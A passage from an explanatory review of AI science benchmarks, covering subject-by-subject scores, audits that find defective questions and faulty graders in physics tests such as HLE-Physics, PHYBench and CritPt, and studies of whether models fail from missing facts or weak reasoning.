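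Marking may also have lowered physics scores on the Research set. In a sample problem about waves in a plasma, most of the points require a particular formula. In a sample chemistry problem about dyes called phthalocyanines, the points are for explanations, such as why the traditional synthesis gives chemists little control over the product, and a vaguer explanation earns half a point. If these samples are typical, a fluent but imprecise answer would earn more in chemistry than in physics. Much of the Research set is also not scientific calculation, because it requires an analysis rather than a number or formula.

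ScienceArena gives a different order. It uses real olympiad papers, with their official marking schemes, from seven contests in physics, five in chemistry and one in biology. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first overall. The table gives each model's plain average score across the contests in each subject, as a percentage of full marks, calculated from the scores that Zhao and colleagues report.

| Model | Physics | Chemistry | Biology |
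|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 72.1% | 89.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 83.4% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 73.2% | 72.2% |

All fourteen models scored higher in physics than in chemistry, although for two of them the difference was under one point. Biology was the highest-scoring subject for ten models and the lowest for two. The biology scores come from a single 2023 exam whose questions had a fixed answer key, such as sets of true-or-false statements, whereas physics and chemistry answers were marked on their working.

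Scores varied more between contests than between subjects. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% on the 2025 European Physics Olympiad and 99% on the 2026 International Physics Olympiad. Scores also depended on how the problems were presented. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the 2025 Chinese Physics Olympiad rose from 76% to 94% when it received each problem one part at a time instead of all at once. The main results for physics and chemistry all use the part-by-part method, so they are probably higher than they would be on tests that ask for a complete solution.

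Chemistry's lower average comes mainly from questions about the structure of molecules. Across all models, answers in stereochemistry, the study of how atoms are arranged in space, received only 34.7% of the available marks. Models scored 78.4% in physical chemistry, which involves the most calculation. This is in the middle of the range for the five branches of physics, from 74.1% in thermodynamics to 83.7% in modern physics. Models therefore did about as well on calculations in chemistry as in physics.

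In one of the stereochemistry failures, Gemini 3.5 Flash was asked to complete a well-known reaction and draw its main product. It recognised the type of reaction and described it fluently, but attached groups of atoms in the wrong places and scored 0 out of 19 on the affected parts. Marking is also least reliable on this kind of question. When four judge models marked 50 answers about structures, each gave at least half a mark too much on between 5 and 21 of them.

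By the summer of 2026, the strongest models scored near the top of the scale in both physics and chemistry. GPT-5.5 averaged 99% of full marks in physics and 91% in chemistry over repeated runs on the international olympiads held that July. It was released in April, before either exam took place.

### Materials science and research questions

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) breaks research projects into 43 kinds of task, with 1,125 questions, all reviewed by specialists. GPT-5 scored 75% in materials science, 69% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics, compared with 86% on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. The GPQA score is an average over several sciences, so the gaps are not comparisons within the same subject. Some of the gap may also reflect the format, since GPQA is multiple-choice and some of the research questions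 are not.

Materials science probably scored highest because many of its questions require the model to recognise a category, which is a different skill from calculating a number. Of its 486 questions, 140 are about classifying the safety of materials, 60 are about corrosion, and 60 are about identifying a type of crystal from X-ray data. The high score is therefore weak evidence of how well models calculate the properties of a material.

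Scores also vary widely between tasks within a single subject. In chemistry, GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule and 23% on working out a molecule's structure from nuclear magnetic resonance data, which records how its atoms respond to a magnetic field. This 62-point gap is four times the gap between GPT-5's best and worst subjects.

Song and colleagues also gave models whole projects, in which they proposed candidates, received simulated results and tried again. Scores on the questions did not always match performance on the projects. Models that did well on single steps of chemical synthesis planned complete routes no better than older specialised programs. Models were poor at predicting the properties of metal complexes, yet several found the most polarisable one among 1.37 million within 100 suggestions. In a project, a model can use the simulated results to recover from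 a wrong prediction, which it cannot do on a single exam question.

### What the changing order implies

| Test | Model | Order of subjects, highest score first |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, Olympiad set | Several | Chemistry, physics, biology |
| FrontierScience, Research set | Several | Chemistry, biology, physics |
| ScienceArena | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Biology, physics, chemistry |
| ScienceArena | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Physics, chemistry, biology |
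| Song and colleagues | GPT-5 | Materials science, biology, then chemistry and physics level |

Physics comes last or joint last in two rows of the table, first in one and second in the others. If one cause held back the whole subject, it should come low in most tests. Kuleshov and colleagues suggest, for example, that models see too little physics text, but that alone cannot explain why the subject's rank varies so much. It could still be part of the explanation, since large differences in difficulty and marking between tests could hide a modest effect.

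Even the branches of chemistry rank differently across benchmarks. Analytical chemistry has the lowest average in QCBench and the highest of five branches in ScienceArena, while inorganic chemistry ranks first in QCBench and second last in ScienceArena. The same label covers different work, since QCBench's analytical problems are calculations and ScienceArena's are largely about interpreting spectra.

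Scores vary more consistently with the kind of task than with the subject. Models lost many marks on problems about positions in the sky and the arrangement of atoms in a molecule, which require keeping track of objects in three dimensions. They did much better on astronomy and chemistry problems that they could solve with formulas. An explanation of the gap between mathematics and science therefore has to account for these differences within each science, and probably needs more than one cause.

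An explanation also has to account for failures that models from different companies share. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they tended to do well and badly on the same kinds of task. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two models' scores was above 0.8. On 4 of 22 questions about making metal-organic frameworks, a class of porous materials, all four models made the same mistake. Song and colleagues think similar training data is the likely cause. Some tasks are also harder than others for any model, which would produce a correlation in scores even without a shared flaw.

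Neither explanation is needed if the reference solution is wrong. Four models that all reach the right answer will all be marked wrong for the same supposed mistake. Because agreement between models is consistent with both a shared weakness and a benchmark error, an expert has to solve the question again to tell which it is.

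## Errors in the questions and in the grading

A model can lose marks for reasons unrelated to its ability. The question may have no single answer, the reference solution may be wrong, or the grader may reject a correct answer. If these defects are more common in physics tests than in mathematics, a model equally good at both subjects will still score lower in physics.

### How defects produce a gap

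Suppose a fraction f of a test's questions are so defective that a model is marked wrong whatever it answers, and the model correctly answers a fraction a of the rest. Its score is then a(1 − f). If a is 95% in both subjects, and f is 5% in mathematics and 40% in physics, the model scores 90% in mathematics and 57% in physics. If f were the same in both subjects, the two scores would be equal, however high f was.

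Defects account for a larger share of a model's failures as the model improves. If a fraction f of the questions have defects, and the model fails all of these but solves a fraction a of the sound questions, then defects account for f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − a)) of its failures. When a fifth of the questions have defects, the share is 33% for a model that solves half of the sound questions and 83% for one that solves 95% of them. Finding that defects explain most of a 2026 model's failures is therefore only weak evidence that they explain most of a 2025 model's failures.

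Writers of difficult tests can unintentionally raise f by keeping only the questions that current models fail. If 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference solutions and a model solves 90% of the others, it fails 95 sound questions and all 50 defective ones. A test made from those failures is 34% defective, compared with 5% for the drafts. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) screened its questions against leading models in this way. Screening has had a similar effect in image recognition. ImageNet-Hard consists of pictures that earlier models had misclassified. According to *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors on it were on pictures flagged as mislabelled.

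### The audit of six physics benchmarks

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published an audit that measured how often such defects occur in physics tests. Most of the team work at Yale, and some at Jump Trading Group, a trading firm that also gave money to the project. The auditors were physicists, from graduate students to professors, who reviewed questions in their own areas of expertise. They sorted the cases into three kinds. A benchmark error is a defect in the question or its reference solution, including a missing assumption that a solver needs to reach the intended answer and cannot infer from the question. A grader error is a correct answer that the scoring program or judge model marked wrong. A model error is a wrong answer to a sound question with a correct reference solution.

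On four of the benchmarks (HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics), the team ran GPT-5.6-Sol and audited only the questions where the original grader rejected every attempt. The model had up to five attempts at each question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. For the audit, physics PhD students read each question, the reference solution, the model's response and an AI's preliminary review. The team dropped every question with a benchmark error.

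Specialists reviewed CMT-Benchmark and CritPt more closely, examining all 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 56 of the 70 in CritPt, whether or not the model had failed them. Each question went to one reviewer, who sketched an approach before reading any reference solution. The reviewer tried to repair any defective question, for instance by adding a missing boundary condition, and the team dropped it only if no defensible repair existed.

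These are the results for the four benchmarks where the team audited only failures:

| Benchmark | Questions | Rejected by the grader | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 502 | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

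The audit included only questions that the model got wrong on every attempt, and it found the model at fault in 12 of 250 cases. This 5% is therefore not the model's error rate. On the HLE-Physics questions that remained after the audit, about 21% of the model's attempts still failed. Specialists found benchmark errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and 21 of the 56 in CritPt.

Two reviewers examined 196 of the 250 rejected questions and chose the same label for 140 of them (71%). A third reviewer settled the rest. Labels assigned at random in the audit's final proportions would have matched about 47% of the time, so the agreement was only moderate. But 34 of the 56 disagreements were about whether the error was in the question or in the grading, and in both cases the model was not at fault. Only the other 22, or 11% of the questions examined, were about whether the model was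 at fault. The reviewers had read an AI's preliminary review, which may have made their labels more alike.

In one grading error, PHYBench's grader gave no credit to an answer that equals the reference solution. Three identical balls touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives √6P/18, which is the reference solution. The grader compares the structure of two formulas by counting the edits that would turn one into the other.

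PRISM-Physics also relies on fixed rules. In one of its problems, about a diver slowing down under water, the reviewer noted that the model's answer and the reference solution were identical, though they differed slightly in notation, such as x(t) in place of x. UGPhysics, whose grader can call on a judge model, had only three grader errors, which suggests that most of the other grader errors came from the fixed rules rather than from anything specific to physics.

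Some benchmark questions contain obvious errors. In an HLE-Physics question about the apparent angles between four stars, the reference solution for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) is −√2. A cosine is never greater than 1, so the ratio cannot be negative. The algebra in the worked solution is right, but the final arithmetic is wrong, and the correct answer is 2 − √2. A PRISM-Physics question about how long an electron took to reach a detector offers three times to choose from but gives neither the distance nor the speed.

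After the corrections, the team retested the models on the remaining questions, with a judge model grading all six benchmarks. The last column below shows what GPT-5.6-Sol would have scored if the only change had been to remove questions, assuming the model had earned no marks on those questions.

| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after | Highest score from removing questions alone |
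|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82% |
| UGPhysics | 100, 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100, 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 18% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 42% |

The scores are averages over four attempts, except for the earlier CritPt score, which is an average over five.

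### How well the corrected scores hold up

The rise on HLE-Physics has the weakest support. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions equals about 95.5 correct answers, which would be 82% of the 116 questions left after 86 were removed. The corrected score of 78.7% is slightly lower, so removing those questions is enough to account for the whole rise. The case for the higher score therefore depends on whether the 86 questions were really defective.

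The score after these removals is uncertain. The auditors looked only at failures, so they could not remove questions where the model had matched a wrong reference solution. In 13 of the 84 HLE-Physics questions that two people reviewed, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. If 13 of the removed questions were sound and the model failed them all, its score would be about 71%, still far above 47%. Ansari and colleagues add that in many of the excluded cases the model's answer was right and the reference solution was wrong, so removing the question lowered the model's score. They do not give a number for these cases.

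On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, removing questions explains only four or five points of the rise in scores. Nearly all of the rise comes from replacing the rule-based graders with a judge model. A judge that was too lenient could have produced the same rise, but the reviewers' labels provide a check. In the audit run, the original PHYBench grader accepted answers to 44 questions and reviewers found correct answers to another 40, for a total of 84 of the 87 remaining questions, or 97%. This is close to the result from separate runs marked by the judge model, in which GPT-5.6-Sol solved 95% of the same questions in at least one of four attempts. Many of the grader errors can also be verified with algebra.

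The old PHYBench grader also ranked the models misleadingly. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.5%, but both scored about 90% after it. The 20-point difference seems to have come from how each model writes its formulas. Contamination may also have raised the corrected scores on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics.

CMT-Benchmark offers stronger evidence. The team kept 49 of the 50 questions and used the same grader before and after, so about 25 points of the 26-point rise must come from the 29 repairs or from chance variation between runs. Kimi K3 also rose from 61.5% to 84.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, rose from 27.5% to 54.6%. If reviewers had simply changed the reference solutions to match GPT-5.6-Sol's answers, a model as weak as Qwen3.8-27B would probably have gained less.

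Repairs can make a question easier, however. One CMT-Benchmark question asks which of four statements about the quantum Ising model, a simplified description of a magnet, are correct. The original left out the number of dimensions, which one of the statements depends on. The repaired version includes it and limits another statement to the only case in which it holds. A solver who would have overlooked that condition is now given it. Ansari and colleagues maintain that their repairs do not simplify the physics, but each repair rests mainly on one reviewer's judgement.

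CritPt, which Zhu, Young and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, is harder to assess because its official reference solutions are secret. Its scoring service returns a total without showing which answers were right, so the auditors had to solve the problems themselves. The score of 32.3% comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the auditors' solutions on the 56 problems in their original wording. Repairing 19 problems and dropping two raised this to 87.5%.

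The defects in the wording therefore lowered the model's score by only about five points. More than a third of the problems had such a defect, so the model must often have solved the intended problem anyway. The official score is still 50 points below the auditors' score on the unrepaired problems. The 14 unaudited problems cannot explain this gap, because the model would have scored 66% on the full set even if it had failed all of them.

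The difference may arise because the official grader rejects correct answers, as PHYBench's did, or because some official solutions are wrong. The team also let GPT-5.6-Sol use tools, which would explain part of the difference if Artificial Analysis did not. The auditors and the model may also have made some of the same mistakes, since auditors could use AI tools as long as they verified the results themselves. Outsiders cannot tell these explanations apart without the official solutions. A true score near 32% is hard to reconcile with the auditors' work, but the evidence for 87.5% is weaker than the evidence for the similar figure on CMT-Benchmark.

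The corrected tests still separate strong models from weak ones. On the same 54 CritPt problems, Claude Fable 5 scored 78.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.6% without tools, and Qwen3.8-27B 28.2%. Many of the weaker models' failures were evidently caused by the models' own mistakes rather than by errors in the questions or grading.

### Other audits

Anthropic describes its own corrected version of CritPt in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document that accompanies the model's release. Experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements (44%) because they were ambiguous, incomplete or contained typos. This share is close to the 38% that Ansari and colleagues found in their subset. Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on this version, averaged over 16 attempts per problem. Anthropic does not mention dropping any problems, so removal is unlikely to explain the high score. However, the company has an interest in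 a good result for its own model, and it used another Claude model as the judge.

Estimates of the share of defective questions in Humanity's Last Exam, the source of HLE-Physics, vary widely. In 2025, the research laboratory FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and judged that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answers. When Phan and colleagues, who created the test, had experts re-check it, the experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The figure for those three subjects rises to 25% with a single reviewer per question.

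A smaller study of physics questions gives a lower rate, 12%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) dropped 11 of 90 questions because of errors found while labelling the steps in models' solutions. One of the dropped questions applies Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a metal part to the number of loadings it survives. The reference solution assumes a limit of 10 million cycles, but 1 million is an equally standard choice. The study had already narrowed its selection before this stage, so 12% is not an estimate for all the physics questions.

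By comparison, Ansari and colleagues removed 43% of the HLE-Physics questions, after looking only at the failures. The physics questions may be worse than those in other subjects, or these auditors may have been stricter about missing assumptions. The corrected score depends heavily on the share of questions that are defective. If GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all the defective questions, removing them would raise its score to 67% if they made up only 29% of the set, and to 56% if they made up 15.4%.

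In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, not just those that a model had failed. Outside experts reviewed each question, several models attempted it eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged. Two independent groups of experts proposed repairs for the defective ones, resulting in 1,143 revised questions. The team could not establish whether the other 689 were valid and put them in a separate category.

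Many of the revisions changed only the worked explanation, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose by 10 points after the revisions, from 33.4% to 43.3%. On those where the question or answer had changed, it rose by 38 points, from 14.4% to 52.5%. If these questions account for the whole overall rise, they make up about 26% of the text-only questions.

GPT-5.2 did better on the repaired questions than on the test as a whole, so the defective questions do not seem to have been unusually hard. This lends some support to removing such questions, as Ansari and colleagues did. Even after the repairs, GPT-5.2 failed 57% of the time. Some of the 689 unresolved questions are probably defective too. Errors in the test accounted for 95% of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures on four physics benchmarks, but that figure can't be assumed to hold for GPT-5.2 on this test.

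Repairs had their clearest effect on SciCode, a test of scientific programming with 65 problems drawn from research in physics, chemistry, biology, materials science and mathematics. The model writes a program for each step of a problem. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found 263 defects in the test, 192 of which could make the grader reject a correct program. They dropped one problem because it had no unique answer and kept the other 64, 63 of which needed corrections.

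SciCode's scoring magnifies each defect. A model gets credit for a problem only if it passes every step, so one wrong reference value makes it fail a problem it otherwise solved. The 192 defects affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. After the repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58.2% to 98.3% on steps and from 23.4% to 92.2% on whole problems. All twelve models gained at least 29 points on steps and 53 on whole problems.

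Hu and colleagues classify 177 of the defects as scientific, meaning that recognising them takes knowledge of the physics or mathematics:

| Kind of defect | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Convention not stated | 77 | A matrix method allows an optional last step that only flips a sign, and the test accepts only answers that include it |
| Wrong reference solution | 33 | A sign error in a formula for rotating a set of functions |
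| Result depends on random numbers | 22 | A simulation of helium passes only with one particular random sequence |
| Test too weak to catch errors | 14 | A symmetrical input stops the calculation early |
| Tolerance too tight | 13 | The permitted error is smaller than ordinary computer arithmetic can achieve |
| Question contradicts reference solution | 9 | The question excludes a boundary that the reference solution includes |
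| Result that nobody can reproduce | 9 | No standard method gives the stated value for a laser beam passing through lenses |

The team kept almost every problem, so removing problems cannot explain the gains. For the four models whose results the team traced in detail, every newly passed step corresponded to a documented correction. The team also made eight tests stricter. The study's main weakness is that the same people found the defects, repaired them and checked the repairs.

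The models' own weaknesses become visible once the defects are corrected. For the scores above, each problem included background material written by an expert. Without this material, GPT-5.5's score on whole problems fell from 90.6% to 65.6%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 87.5% to 51.6%. In one problem, three models used the textbook form of an equation instead of the unusual form given in the question.

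### Defects in mathematics benchmarks

Mathematics tests have also had many defects. Epoch AI found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, close to the share of HLE-Physics questions that Ansari and colleagues removed. The two figures may be based on different definitions of an error, but they don't support the idea that mathematics questions have far fewer errors than physics questions.

Errors also occur in much simpler mathematics. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) reports that some mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reappear in later benchmarks whose makers assumed the original answers were correct. Formal statements, which are written for a computer to check, can also be wrong because the translation may not match the theorem. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that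 people had written and reviewed. An AI audit then revealed mistakes in 11 of them. By October 2026, a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 corrections for mistakes of this kind.

The defects seem to differ between the two subjects. Among the mathematics questions that did not pass the initial check, Zhai and colleagues report that over 92% had a valid problem statement, but 37% had an answer that was definitely wrong. Among the physics questions that did not pass, reviewers could confirm only 30% of the statements as valid, and they could not decide about most of the others. The most common fault they identified in the physics statements was ambiguity or contradiction. When a mathematical statement is clear, an expert can usually work out whether the answer is right. In one case, the stated formula for the dimension of a space disagreed with direct calculation for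 small values of n. A physics question that leaves out an assumption may give an expert nothing definite to calculate.

These percentages cover only questions that failed the initial check, so they do not show which subject had more defects overall. Among questions with a corrected statement or answer, scores rose most in physics and in biology and medicine, which suggests that defects had lowered scores more in those subjects.

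Newer collections of research mathematics can have fairly few flawed questions. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), four mathematics PhD students rated research-level problems, and 93.5% of their reviews gave the problem full marks for stating its assumptions and being well-posed. The students chose problems they felt familiar with, and these ratings don't cover the answers.

Mathematics has its clearest advantage in grading, because many mathematics tests ask for a whole number or another exact value. Physics answers more often contain symbols, units and rounded decimals, which leave more ways to write the same result. The rope problem could not have caused a grader error if its answer had been an integer. Rule-based graders can still reject correct mathematical formulas, as they do in physics. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its matching rule for MATH, a set of competition problems,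 does not recognise every equivalent form.

The other large difference is that Epoch AI had already corrected FrontierMath by the summer of 2026, while the published CritPt score of 32% still came from CritPt's original version. GPT-6 Astra missed only about one problem in FrontierMath's hardest tier, so hardly any problems there can still have a defect that makes the grader reject correct answers.

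The same reasoning applies to DOoM, a Russian-language test from 2025 that used one program to grade both subjects. GPT-5 scored 91% in mathematics, so defects cannot have lowered that score by more than 9 points. It scored 50% in physics, where defects could have lowered the score by up to 50 points. Only an audit of those physics problems could show how much of the 41-point gap came from GPT-5's own errors.

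## Recalling scientific facts and reasoning with them

Faulty questions and graders do not account for every wrong answer, since weaker models still failed many of the physics questions that passed expert review. One explanation is that these models reason well enough but do not recall the right fact. In the problem of the star behind the dust, for example, a solver may do the algebra correctly but use a formula that has no term for dust.

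A model that never learned a formula gives the same wrong answer as one that learned it but does not retrieve it, so researchers have to change something, such as the prompt, to find out which problem a model has. The first problem requires more training data or a reference book, while the second may require only a better prompt or more reasoning before the answer.

### Giving models the facts

In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a three-step method called KRUX to supply models with the facts and measure how much scores rose.

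1. *Collect reasoning.* A source model answers a science question and writes out its reasoning.
2. *Extract the facts.* DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model from 2025, turns that reasoning into a list of short, general statements, such as that a gallon holds 16 cups. Its instructions are to leave out anything specific to the question.
3. *Add them to the prompt.* The model under test receives the statements in random order, followed by the question. Its score is an average over five random orders.

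Li and colleagues compared two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with versions of the same models that had extra training on written-out reasoning. They tested the models on GPQA, LAB-Bench (practical problems from biology laboratories) and MMLU-Pro (a broad multiple-choice test).

| Test | Model | On its own | With DeepSeek-R1's statements | Best reasoning-trained version, without statements |
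|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen | 35.3% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| GPQA | Llama | 28.1% | 43.6% | 39.4% |
| LAB-Bench | Qwen | 32.4% | 41.4% | 35.6% |
| LAB-Bench | Llama | 33.6% | 42.3% | 36.6% |

With the statements, the ordinary models scored four to six points higher than the best reasoning-trained versions, a relative difference of 10% to 16%. Llama on its own scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA, so most of these questions were far too hard for it.

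The reasoning-trained models also gained from the statements. The next table gives GPQA scores for the ordinary models and for versions trained only on mathematics, which should have learned little new science. The baseline is each model's score when given statements from its own reasoning.

| Model | With its own statements | With DeepSeek-R1's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 34.2% | 47.2% |
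| Qwen, trained on mathematical reasoning | 39.5% | 53.5% |
| Llama | 29.1% | 43.6% |
| Llama, trained on mathematical reasoning | 36.2% | 53.8% |

DeepSeek-R1's statements added 13 to 18 points, and the training added 5 to 10. The models were limited by their reasoning as well as by missing facts. Given the same facts, the trained versions still did better on GPQA, but even they missed almost half of the questions. On LAB-Bench, however, mathematical training gave Qwen no advantage once both versions had the statements.

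### Whether the statements gave away answers

Even a general statement can narrow down the answer. One GPQA question describes a gene therapy that makes cells skip a faulty section of a gene, and asks which of four structures (a lariat, antisense, R-loops or the polyA tail) is not involved. Two of DeepSeek-R1's statements are that R-loops are not directly involved in the relevant kind of splicing and that adding the polyA tail is unrelated to skipping. With these statements, a model that knows nothing else can choose between two options instead of four.

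Li and colleagues inspected the statements from 300 reasoning traces for such leaks and found none that gave away the final answer, though the gene-therapy example from their own appendix comes close. They also gave the ordinary models statements extracted from those models' own reasoning, and scores barely changed. This check can detect DeepSeek-R1 adding facts during extraction, but it would miss a leaked conclusion. A model given its own conclusion will probably repeat its earlier answer, so its score will stay the same. Giving it DeepSeek-R1's conclusion would raise the score, because DeepSeek-R1 is right more often.

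In another check, on MMLU-Pro, Li and colleagues mixed the statements for each question with statements for five other questions in the same subject. Qwen's gain fell from 9.8 points to 5.9, and Llama's from 12.8 to 10.4. The mix still included the original statements and any hints they contained, so the gains are best read as an upper limit on how many points these models lose because they lack facts.

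KRUX also has no separate mathematics test for comparison. Statements from a stronger model might raise mathematics scores just as much, for example by supplying a useful theorem that the weaker model failed to recall. In that case, trouble with recall would lower scores in both subjects and explain none of the difference between them.

### Facts that models hold but do not retrieve

Li and colleagues turned the statements from the mathematics-trained models into a multiple-choice quiz, with five to seven options per question, to test whether the ordinary models lacked the facts or failed to recall them. The ordinary models scored between 71% and 82%, always within about two points of the trained versions, so mathematical training had evidently taught the models few of these facts. Yet ordinary Qwen's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 59.0% to 63.7% when it was given the trained version's statements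 instead of its own.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model recall facts it has already learned. The quiz supports this, although picking a fact from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. The trained model's statements may also include some of its conclusions, which would raise the score without any improvement in recall.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, dealt with leaks more strictly. They asked general-knowledge questions of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with or without writing out its thinking first. They extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking and removed any statement that tied the question to the correct answer or the model's own answer. Then they turned thinking off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless filler of the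 same length. For example, it answered wrongly when asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but named the right king after reading a list of the first nine.

Part of the benefit of thinking did not depend on what the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Compared with no thinking, accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation before it answers.

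A model that recalls facts in this way may also recall them wrongly. On the first set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in the model's thinking was correct, and 26.4% of the time when at least one was false. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. A false fact probably does more harm in a calculation than in a trivia question, since one misremembered formula is usually enough to make the result wrong.

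Newer models store much more than they readily recall, according to Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they asked it to complete the text leading up to that fact. To check whether the model could recall it, they asked about the fact without that text, in two wordings and in both directions (where a band first played, and which band first played there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without thinking first, they could not recall 25% to 33%.

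Some of the difference between stored and known facts comes from how the two are defined. A fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, and as known only if it passes all four other tests. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would appear to store 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) and know 66% (0.9⁴), even though no test was harder than another. Real results for the same fact are not independent, so the distortion is probably smaller. The effect of thinking is easier to trust because it is measured on the same four questions, with and without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

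*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested four reasoning models on general-knowledge questions, with and without an explicit instruction to think step by step. The models did not do their best reasoning for recall without the instruction, though they do not need it in mathematics or programming. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to factual questions improved their recall. They were probably weaker at first because developers have mostly used this kind of training on mathematics, code and tool use. If so, this could be one reason a model reasons more thoroughly when solving a mathematics problem than when recalling a physical law.

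All three studies concern facts such as names, dates and places. The ideal gas law appears in far more texts than the venue of a band's first concert, so models should recall it more easily. Specialised formulas may be more like rare facts. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models stored rare facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often, and the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points.

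Other results from Li and colleagues suggest that poor recall does not explain all the errors. They collected 1,260 science questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini got wrong with a small allowance for thinking and right with a large one. In a sample of 80, human reviewers attributed 90% of the failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Across several models, a larger allowance also helped more on questions with numbers than on those without. But the reviewers' labels may understate the role of recall, because when a model remembers the right formula only after thinking for a long time, its shorter attempt can look like poor reasoning.

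### Pairs of problems with the same steps

IsoSci takes a different approach. Instead of supplying facts, Abdaljalil and colleagues compared models' results on its matched pairs, which share solution steps but not the facts needed. These are the steps for the gas and the weak acid:

| | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 2.0 moles of an ideal gas at 300 K fill 49.2 litres. What is the pressure in atmospheres? | A weak acid has a concentration C of 0.10 M and a dissociation constant Kₐ of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. What is the pH? |
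| Recall | P = nRT/V, with R = 0.0821 | pH = −log₁₀ √(KₐC) |
| Substitute | 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 | −log₁₀ √(1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.10) |
| Compute | 1.0 | 2.87 |

Abdaljalil and colleagues give each problem to a reasoning model and a standard one, or to a single model with its reasoning mode on and off. They count a gain when the reasoning version is right and the standard version is wrong. They argue that if reasoning improves the procedure, gains should appear on both problems in a pair, but if it mainly helps the model find a particular fact, gains should appear on only one.

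Most pairs began with a problem from an existing test, the source, for which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a partner, the target. Let k_s be the number of pairs with a gain only on the source, k_t the number with a gain only on the target, and k_b the number with gains on both. The share of gains that Abdaljalil and colleagues attribute to knowledge is then

p_know = (k_s + k_t) / (k_s + k_t + k_b).

| Comparison | Pairs with a gain on one problem | Pairs with gains on both | p_know |
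|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 17 | 2 | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 77.8% |
| All five | 63 | 6 | 91.3% |

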